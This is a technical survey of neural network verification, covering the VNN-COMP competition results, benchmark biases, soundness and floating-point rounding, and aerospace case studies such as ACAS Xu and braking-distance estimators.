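Researchers test how well verifiers work on trained networks in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

A problem here consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and run every tool on rented cloud machines that cost the same. Each team chooses one of three machines. One has 64 processor cores, and the other two have fewer cores but also a graphics card. The time limits within a benchmark usually add up to six hours at most. Tools earn no extra points for answering faster within the time limit.

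Every benchmark has the same weight. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so the maximum total for the 24 benchmarks in 2026 was 2,400. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers.

| Tool | Score 2026 (max. 2,400) | Proved | Violated | Wrong | Score 2025 (max. 1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
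| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1,566.9 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 | 987.2 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | – |
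| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 | 593.3 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 | – |

The "wrong" column also includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. This matters for Agate, whose developer found that a last-minute bug had garbled its counterexamples. The penalties also changed the ranking higher up, where NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT if its 94 errors had not erased its points on two benchmarks.

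Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines most of the known techniques, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the main track and 9 in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082. The number was higher in 2026, but the main track had grown by half, so the increase does not measure progress.

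ACAS Xu is a better yardstick because its networks and properties have stayed the same. Some of the original runs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware.

### What the scores depend on

One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, entered a simple tool called SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging an input towards a violation. If this fails, it tries to prove the requirement with CROWN and then α-CROWN, but it never splits a problem into cases, as branch and bound does. SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the counterexamples in the competition are therefore easy to find, and branch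 and bound helps mainly with proofs.

The totals also depend heavily on a single benchmark. safeNLP, which is about classifying sentences, supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems, all for networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Excluding it lowers the share of the main track that SuperSimple decides from 46% to 32%, but lowers the winner's share only from 94% to 91%. In the scores, problems from small benchmarks carry more weight, because a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as safeNLP.

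People who propose benchmarks also select for difficulty, and Kaulen's own benchmark allows an estimate of how much this matters. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained specifically to be robust and easy to verify, testing 10,000 robustness properties for each. With 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the 60,000. For the competition, he then drew 60 properties, sorted by how long they had taken; α,β-CROWN had timed out on 18 of them. On this selection, with the same networks but less time per problem, it decided 63%.

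Two other image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, left out every image that plain CROWN could already prove robust. This helps tell good tools apart, but it also means that success rates in the competition poorly predict how many properties an engineer could prove for their own network.

An engineer would also lack the teams' preparation. Teams may configure their tools separately for each benchmark, and many benchmarks return year after year. NNV's developers, for example, choose its sequence of methods to suit the benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers do no tuning. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions. Teams also propose benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in 2026, although other tools outscored α,β-CROWN on three of those seven.

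These comparisons don't measure whether a property is worth proving. One benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, compares a network's output with a randomly chosen number. Even the ACAS Xu problems no longer match their requirements exactly. The competition checks property 3, about an intruder straight ahead, on all 45 networks, although the requirement applies to only 42. A counterexample on one of the other three earns the verifier 10 points but does not show that the system is doing anything wrong.

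### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it. The smallest networks that were hard to verify have 275 parameters. They come from lsnc, the benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, where only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any properties.

This contrast arises partly because a small input set leaves few neurons unstable. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow changes to a single pixel, while others cover all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and the winner decided 99 of its 100 problems. But its properties only allow the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a camera on a moving robot will shake.

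The results for Kaulen's six classifiers get worse as the perturbations get larger. In the figures below, a perturbation of 2/255 means that each colour value of each pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of objects. The last column gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its robustness was proved.

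| Perturbation | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Even 8/255 is a slight change to a picture, and a classifier that gets 57% of images right would be of little use in a car. The proofs apply to networks that lost much of their accuracy so that they could be verified.

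Results also depend on the network's architecture. The two vision transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters, roughly 1/2,000 as many as VGGNet-16, and their developers had already simplified them for verification. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. On traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any property, though α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 problems. The winner left 209 problems in the main track undecided, 205 of them from seven image-recognition benchmarks.

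For wide networks, verifiers run out of memory before they run out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but computing CROWN bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took nearly 27 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the largest graphics card in the competition.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two graphics cards. Splitting both the weights and the intermediate results halved memory use, but their program then had to fall back on interval bounds for some neurons. On a six-layer network, the final bounds were still sound but were off by more than 700, which made them too loose to be useful. Splitting only the stored weights, and reassembling each layer when it was needed, gave exactly the same bounds as a single card and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%. An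 early measurement suggested a 27-fold advantage, but they later noticed that the two versions were not processing the same workload. During branch and bound, the slopes α take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights does not remove the memory limit.

A verifier can also cut the network itself into parts. It first proves that the outputs of one part stay within some range, then assumes that range as the input set of the next part. If the range is too wide, the later proof fails and the verifier has to go back and refine the range. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues used this method to verify nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers did. Their test covered 7 networks and 140 properties, too few to tell how widely the advantage holds.

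When exact analysis isn't feasible, some tools provide a weaker guarantee than a proof. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a mode of NNV that runs the network on sampled inputs and derives a statistical guarantee from the results. It works for any architecture and takes little more time than running the network. But the guarantee limits only how often the outputs are likely to fall outside a range, so rare violations remain possible, as with testing.

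### Is a "proved" verdict really a proof?

In the competition, a "proved" result counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some false proofs may therefore go undetected, so the counts of wrong answers are lower bounds.

The competition score counts a correct guess the same as a proof, so SobolBox can score well without proving anything. It runs the network on well-spread sample inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. In 2026 the organisers credited it with 115 of a possible 139 proofs on ACAS Xu, with no errors there. In 2025 they credited it with 1,122 proofs over the whole main track, more than PyRAT had.

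ACT's result on the vision transformers is harder to judge, because the published results don't show whether its proofs are valid. The organisers credited ACT with proving all 200 properties, while the next-best tool proved 123. This could be a breakthrough, but ACT's other results make that doubtful. On the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have an architecture that verifiers handle better, it decided 49 of 200 problems, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. It also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, because its creators had removed the images for which a strong search found a counterexample, a weakness they warn about themselves.

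#### Tests with known answers

One remedy is to build problems whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU does this with 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. Its creator, Edoardo Manino, translated them into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly, while CORA made one error and SuperSimple made fourteen. The test is a good check of how a verifier handles ReLUs, but its networks are untrained and have only one hidden layer. It would not reveal a bug in the code for image-processing layers.

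In *SoundnessBench*, Xingjian Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from trained networks instead. Most verifiers find an ordinary counterexample within seconds and never attempt a proof, so it can't be used to test their proofs. The researchers therefore developed a training method that plants counterexamples the usual searches miss. Because these counterexamples are known, any verdict of "proved" on a property they violate must be false. The method exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

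The 2026 competition included a version with 60 problems. Hiding the violations evidently made them harder to find. SuperSimple, which finds most violations elsewhere, found none here, and PyRAT found only 7. α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck 39. Five tools all proved the same 14 other properties, which are presumably true. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

That single error decided the benchmark. α,β-CROWN had 59 correct answers and scored 440 points, while vibecheck had 53 correct answers, left seven problems undecided and scored 530. Penalizing a wrong answer this heavily is sensible for a tool meant to certify aircraft or cars, because engineers who get an "unknown" know they still have work to do, but a false proof can lead them to stop checking.

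### Rounding

A verifier can have no bugs and still prove something that is false of the program in use. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. But the common 32-bit floating-point format cannot store 16,777,217, so a program that adds from left to right rounds the first result back to 16,777,216 and gets 0. A program that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. If the property requires an output of at least 0.5, only the second program satisfies it, although both run the same network on the same input.

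Graphics cards divide long sums among many small processors and then combine the parts. Different hardware may do this in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. The change matters mainly near the boundary between satisfying and violating the property, where a search that stops at the first violation will often end.

The organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples broke a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when the organisers ran the network themselves. The second also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of breaking it. The numbers of wrong answers changed as follows.

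| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. The number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same, so all 433 additional errors were verdicts of "proved". If a verifier proves that an output is always above 0, and another tool submits an input with an output of 0.0000005, that input satisfies the property, but the second scoring counted it as a refutation because of the tolerance. The second scoring therefore penalized correct proofs of properties that hold only narrowly, along with any false proofs, so the counts do not show how many of the 433 proofs were wrong.

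The stricter rules of 2026 have not ended such contradictions. An adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track has 50 problems. Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 violations each, and record no errors. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counts as both proved and violated. The likely cause is the tolerance of 0.0001 still allowed on a counterexample's output.

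A verifier can account for its own rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but for the 2026 competition they chose a machine with a graphics card. Rounding this way guarantees correct limits for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the program in use does its own rounding. In the example with three numbers, a verifier that adds the large ones first gets exactly 1 without rounding, and proves the property for a program that outputs 0. A safety margin helps if it exceeds the program's largest possible rounding error, but someone has to establish how large that error can be.

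The thorough solution is to verify the program itself, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems in C for this purpose and uses them to compare eight verifiers for ordinary software. The largest network has 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet-16. Such a proof also covers only the program as written, so an engineer who changes the order of a sum has to verify the program again.

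Engineers often round the weights too, to save memory, so the network they install is not the one they verified. NNV can prove a property for all weights within a given range, and therefore for every rounding that stays within that range. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers. They let the weights of one layer vary by as much as storing them in 8 bits could change them, and proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The analysis becomes much slower when several layers vary at once, and it does not yet account for rounding in the calculations that follow.

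### Proofs that another program can check

Bugs in the verifier are easier to guard against than rounding in the installed program. Checkable proofs, like those Marabou can write out, guard against such bugs and would be especially useful for a tool like vibecheck, most of which an AI agent wrote. Both Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, the organisers count "proved" verdicts without checking any proofs, and the results don't measure how much extra work writing them would take.

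A rough calculation shows how large the proofs could be. Even with clipping, Zhou and colleagues needed 1.5 million cases for the ACAS Xu benchmark, and a proof needs multipliers for each case. With one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 neurons, the proofs would take up 3.6 gigabytes, for networks of about 13,000 parameters each. Many multipliers would be zero and need no space, but a neuron can also need more than one. Checking the proofs also takes time, especially if the checker uses exact arithmetic to avoid its own rounding errors. It would then reject any case that the verifier had closed only because of rounding, and the verifier would have to split that case further.

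Checking proofs about transformers would require more than linear arithmetic. To determine whether ACT's 200 proofs are valid, a checker would also have to confirm that the linear bounds on each softmax function enclose it.

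## Case studies with real requirements

The ACAS Xu benchmark began as ten requirements for a collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues checked all ten with Reluplex in 2017. The best verifiers now finish the benchmark in minutes. In the table, COC stands for "clear of conflict", and each time is the total for all the runs that finished.

| No. | Requirement | Networks | Verdict in 2017 | Hours |
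|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for COC stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no COC | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: no COC | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
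| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
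| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

That makes 171 checks, with 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. The runs that finished took 244 hours. The competition has 186 problems because it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. The property holds in 139 of the problems and fails in the other 47.

Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 violations. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. The advisory with the lowest score wins, and the property requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score of the five. Nearly every network violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even though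 the intruder is far away. This explains why "clear of conflict" doesn't get the lowest score, but it is less clear why it should get the highest, worse than a turn in the opposite direction.

For property 8, Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network because it disagreed with its lookup table. The discrepancy had already appeared in simulations.

Several of the proofs cover less than the wording suggests, as with property 3. Property 6 defines "sufficiently far away" as at least 12,000 feet, but it also requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's, which is less than a thousandth of all possible relative headings. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by a hundredth of a degree. Christensen and colleagues point out more generally that proving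 selected properties doesn't show that a network agrees with the whole table, which is why they add a table-based fallback.

### A collision-avoidance network without a table

In 2023, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error, in this case in a simulator. Unlike the developers of ACAS Xu, Boeing had no table in which to look up the right answer. Pilots had already flown the network in a controlled experiment with two small aircraft. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and one output, the rate at which the ownship should turn.

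The main requirement was to stay at least 2,000 metres from the intruder. That concerns a whole flight, and a proof about a whole flight would need the closed loop. The three researchers instead looked at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network's next turn lets the distance shrink. If both aircraft fly at speed v, the distance changes at the rate

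v·(cos α − cos φ),

where α is the angle between the intruder's course and the line joining the two aircraft, and φ is the same angle for the ownship after its turn. Both angles lie between 0 and 180 degrees, where the cosine only falls, so the distance shrinks exactly when α is larger than φ. This happens when the ownship turns further to the right, in degrees, than the intruder's heading relative to its own. The trigonometry has disappeared, and what remains is a linear condition that Marabou can handle.

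For example, suppose the intruder is on the right and heading 2 degrees further left than the ownship, so the two are slowly converging. The ownship must then turn at least 2 degrees left in the next second. It can turn at most 3 degrees per second, so the researchers considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice makes a difference. They tried a range of directions to the intruder and found a violation for every one. They suspect that training in the simulator rarely reached such situations.

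They then wrote down six encounters in which a pilot would know what to do, and the network met expectations in only one. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows the success and one of the failures. The ownship always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it does not always turn away when an approaching intruder has reached the minimum distance.

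The researchers had to work around two limitations of Marabou. It did not support the tanh function in the output layer, so they removed tanh and translated each limit on its output into a limit on its input, which is equivalent because tanh always increases. Marabou also accepts only linear relations, but one input equals another multiplied by the sine of a third, so they fixed the third input, an angle, in each run. This second workaround matters more because a proof would hold only for the chosen angle, though any counterexample found is still valid.

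### Boeing's image classifier and landing assistant

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) checked two other Boeing networks with Venus, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. One looks at camera images during an approach and reports a vehicle, a person or, if it is confident of neither, a novel object. This network has about 100,000 neurons and takes 195,075 input values. Venus could not write out the optimisation problem until its developers changed it to use the sparse connections in image-processing layers, where each neuron depends on only a few neurons in the layer before.

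The property was local robustness around 20 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. Each check could take two hours.

| Largest change to each input value | Robust | Not robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In one of the counterexamples at 0.01, the network classified a vehicle as a novel object. If the input values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the 26 proofs in the table guarantee almost nothing about real images that the network had not already classified. One step on a camera's 256-step colour scale is then about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is a quarter of a step, and no other picture from such a camera lies within that distance of the original.

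The other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It takes the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of a vehicle on the ground, and estimates the probability of a collision. If the estimate is above 0.75, the system aborts the landing. The network's output layer uses the sigmoid, another increasing curve that the verifier could not handle, so Kouvaros and colleagues also converted the threshold to its value before the sigmoid, ln 3 (about 1.1).

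The test used 50 simulated situations that ended safely and 50 that ended in a collision, all of which the network had classified correctly. For the safe situations, the classification stayed the same when all inputs changed at once by up to 1.5. For the collisions, changes of up to 0.05 could alter the classification in two of the 50 situations, and changes of up to 1.5 could alter it in five. Every check took less than a second.

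Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that the network may be right in the five cases that failed, because a large enough change to the inputs can turn a collision into a near miss. If the network is wrong, these failures matter, because failing to predict a collision is the dangerous error. Local robustness assumes that the right answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood, and nobody had checked that here. The size of the neighbourhoods is also unclear, because the same number limits changes in position, heading and speed, and they give no units.

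Another test changed one input at a time, which corresponds to a fault in one sensor. Three collision cases failed when the ground vehicle's speed was changed by 1, compared with one for each of the other seven inputs. An engineer can use this result to identify the sensor whose accuracy matters most.

### Estimating when a part will wear out

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, verified a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from a recent series of measurements. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) turned several of the network's requirements into properties, including stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small disturbance of the measurements changes the estimate by no more than a set amount. Monotonicity means that the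 estimated life does not get longer if a measure of wear climbs more steeply over the period that the network sees. The Collins problems in the yearly competition also include "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in a given range whenever the measurements lie in given ranges.

A maintenance engineer would want these properties to hold for every possible history of a bearing, but the tools could not check that, so Kirov and colleagues checked them around each point of the test data. They used abstract interpretation, the general theory behind bound propagation, and searched for counterexamples by simulation, which can settle cases that the bounds leave open. They left for future work the question of how much is lost by checking only around the test points. Until that is known, the result depends on how well the test data cover the ways bearings wear out.

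Collins used the same estimator in ForMuLA, a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. According to EASA, the project's April 2023 report demonstrated that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification. EASA also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models, and the report recommends no particular tool. The bearing estimator was a relatively low-risk place to start because its output goes to maintenance staff on the ground, who have time to question it.

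### Braking distance

A crew about to land needs to know whether the aircraft can stop before the end of the runway. Airbus has a physics model that computes the braking distance, but it takes too much memory and time to run on board. A small neural network can replace it. The safety requirement in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) is that the network must never give a shorter distance than the physics model.

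Ordinary training aims for small errors in either direction, and the resulting network under-estimated the distance in 55% of the test cases. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed amount to every prediction. By adding enough, and training the network to take the addition into account, Ducoffe could guarantee that it under-estimates in at most 0.04% of cases. This raised the average squared error from about 5 to 94. The guarantee is statistical, so it depends on which landings count as typical.

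A proof for every landing is harder because it must compare the network with the physics model, which is a black box to any verifier. Ducoffe uses the fact that a faster aircraft needs more runway. Suppose the model gives 800 metres at one speed and 940 metres at a slightly higher one. At every speed in between, it gives at most 940 metres. If bound propagation proves that the network's output is at least 940 metres over that whole range, the network never under-estimates there. The engineers repeat this for every cell of a grid that covers the input domain. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the cell for the network without running the physics model again.

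For the proof to hold, the network has to over-estimate by at least 140 metres at the lower of the two speeds. A finer grid reduces the excess but needs more runs of the physics model and more proofs. In one experiment, a network with such a guarantee had a typical error of 446, compared with 3.3 for a network trained only for accuracy. Estimates that pessimistic could lead crews to avoid runways that are long enough.

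Airbus researchers also want the network itself to be monotonic. If a brake gets worse and nothing else changes, the estimated distance must not get shorter. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* that regulators may one day require formal verification of such properties. Their method, which also appears in Vidot's doctoral thesis (2022), *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, encodes two copies of the network in a single mixed-integer program, one for the better brakes and one for the worse, and searches for a case where the worse brakes get a shorter estimated distance. It also measures the share of the input space that violates the property. The run in the 2024 paper took less than ten hours on a laptop.

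A property that compares two runs of the same program is called a hypersafety property. Such properties are common in engineering, but until recently the standard file format for verifiers could not express them directly. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial held at Airbus, uses braking-distance networks as its running example.

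### How engineers write a property down

That format is VNN-LIB. Engineers give the verifier two files, one with the network and one with the property. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, the property file describes a counterexample. For property 3 of ACAS Xu it would contain lines like these (the real file uses rescaled inputs):

```
(assert (>= X0 1500))
(assert (<= X0 1800))
...
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
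(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

X0 is the distance to the intruder and Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". The operator comes first, so the last four lines mean that Y0 is no higher than any other score. If some input satisfies every line, the network breaks the property. Negating a requirement takes some care. For example, Property 7 forbids two advisories, strong left and strong right, so a counterexample needs only one of them to have the lowest score, and the file must join the two cases with "or".

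*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with the first version of VNN-LIB. Nobody had formally defined its grammar, so verifiers accept different dialects. Users could not specify whether a verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses. Each file could refer to only one network with one input and one output, which ruled out comparing two runs.

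Engineers got around the last limit by building the requirement into the network. To check monotonicity, they can construct a larger network that takes an input x and an increase t. It feeds x to one copy of the original network and x + t to another, then subtracts the first output from the second. The property file then only has to specify a check for a negative result when t is positive. This works, but Roy and colleagues raise two objections to merging networks. The verifier treats the two copies as separate networks, so it cannot reuse results from one for the other. The verified file also differs from the one that runs on the aircraft, so an unnoticed mistake in the construction could make the proof worthless.

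Version 2.0 lets a property refer to several networks and state that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The second option is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining or rounding. Engineers can set conditions on values inside the network and must declare the type of number for every input and output. If they choose exact real numbers, they explicitly accept that rounding may invalidate the result. Roy and colleagues also defined the meaning of every expression mathematically and checked the definitions with the proof assistant Agda.

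Sharing information between copies should make comparisons faster, but they remain difficult because two copies have twice as many ReLUs. Proving that no small change anywhere in the input space alters the output much also takes two copies, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues succeeded only on small networks. The new format also offers only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, so a property still cannot include the sine that caused problems in the Marabou study. An engineer could now put the sine in a small second network instead.

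### Do these properties say anything about safety?

Khlaaf and Ryan, who work on the assurance of safety-critical systems, argue that much of this effort does not address the requirement. They say that a proof of local robustness around chosen points supports no clear claim about safety. They also doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification for perception systems, which interpret camera images and similar data.

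The case studies support the complaint that robustness is proved only around chosen points. Katz and colleagues tested robustness at five arbitrary points, and so did Liu, Cofer and Osipychev. Kouvaros and colleagues used 20 images. Each proof covers every input in the neighbourhood of its point, but extending the result to all other inputs requires ordinary statistics. If 20 out of 20 randomly chosen images are robust, we can be 95% confident only that at least 86% of such images are. Tests would support the same kind of conclusion. The counterexamples are more useful, because one bad case is enough to reveal a weakness. In the Marabou study, a change of 0.02 in the rescaled inputs, or 3.6 degrees for an angle, switched the advice from a hard left turn to a right turn. An aircraft with slightly noisy sensors might swing back and forth between the two.

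One answer to the objection is to verify whole regions. Ducoffe divided a three-dimensional part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and checked that the advice stays the same within each. Fast bounds proved this for 74% of the boxes in 15 minutes, while a complete method took 198 hours. According to MathWorks, Collins went further and divided a network's entire input space into regions, then tried to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each one. Such a proof supports a safety claim, but it requires a network with few inputs and a trusted table or formula to measure the error against. ACAS Xu and braking distance meet both conditions, but camera images have too many inputs and no such table or formula.

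For images, researchers have tried to make the perturbations physically meaningful. Kouvaros and colleagues point to work on changes in contrast and colour saturation, and call for specifications that go beyond local robustness. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses tiny camera movements. These perturbations are an improvement on changing every pixel independently, because an engineer can compare their size with what happens in use. But each check still starts from one picture whose correct label is known, and a proof about that picture doesn't establish what the network will do with a vehicle it has never seen.

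So the objection applies to perception but mostly not to small networks that replace a known function. Cofer similarly argues that perception networks are the hardest to verify because of their size and requirements. He suggests that certification should start with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, or with uses where a failure does little harm.

### How typical these cases are

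Most published work is further from practice than the cases above. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) searched four digital libraries for studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings, and kept 46 of an initial 916 papers. Controllers were the most common subject, followed by decision rules from reinforcement learning and by perception. For about a dozen studies, the review lists only a type of network, such as recurrent or spiking, as the application.

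The networks were small or medium-sized. Newcomb and Ochoa found that many evaluations used small benchmarks from one field, without real-world validation. Only seven of the 46 studies explicitly discussed limitations or threats to validity, and another six did so in part. Nearly all the studies applied formal methods after training, and few fed the results back into the model.

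## Finding the cause of a failure, and trying to repair the model

A model may have nothing wrong with it even when a check does not end in "proved". In the 2017 ACAS Xu study, 35 of the 36 violations turned out to be acceptable. Before engineers change a model, they need to know which of five things has happened: the verifier left the question undecided, rounding produced a counterexample that the installed program handles correctly, the counterexample lies outside the operating domain, the property is stricter than the requirement, or the model really breaks the requirement.

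### Telling the causes apart

Four questions, asked in this order, separate the causes.

| Question | Cause if the answer is no | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Did the verifier return a counterexample? | Undecided case | Allow more time or split the input set |
| Does the installed program break the property on that input? | Numerical artefact | Try to prove the property with a margin |
| Can the input occur in use? | Counterexample outside the operating domain | Narrow the input set and verify again |
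| Is the output unacceptable in the application? | Property stricter than the requirement | Correct the property and verify again |

If all four answers are yes, the violation is real. A computer can check the first two questions in seconds, so they come first. The other two need people who know the application.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verifiers can show how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This time the property is y ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 1) gives y = 2, so the verdict is "violated", which answers the first question.

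A verifier's log is easy to misread when there is no counterexample. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the value that branch and bound computes for each case, a lower limit on how far the output stays on the right side of the property. A positive value proves the case, while a negative one usually means only that the verifier has to split it further. Splitting nearly always raises the value. On four of the five networks tested, the value never fell along 97 to 99% of the search paths, and on the fifth this was true of 72%. If the values are still rising when time runs out, it makes sense to allow more time.

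Running the installed program once, on the hardware that will be used, answers the second question. In the example, the output exceeds the limit by 0.5, far more than rounding could explain in such a small network. Rounding could explain an output of 1.50000001, which is barely over the limit.

For the third question, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are shares of the same total, so they never add up to more than 1 and (1, 1) cannot occur. Removing only that point from the input set would not make the property hold, since (0.9, 0.9) also breaks it. Adding the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 removes every counterexample, because y is never larger than x₁ + x₂. The condition has to be justified by what is known about the application, not by the network's failure.

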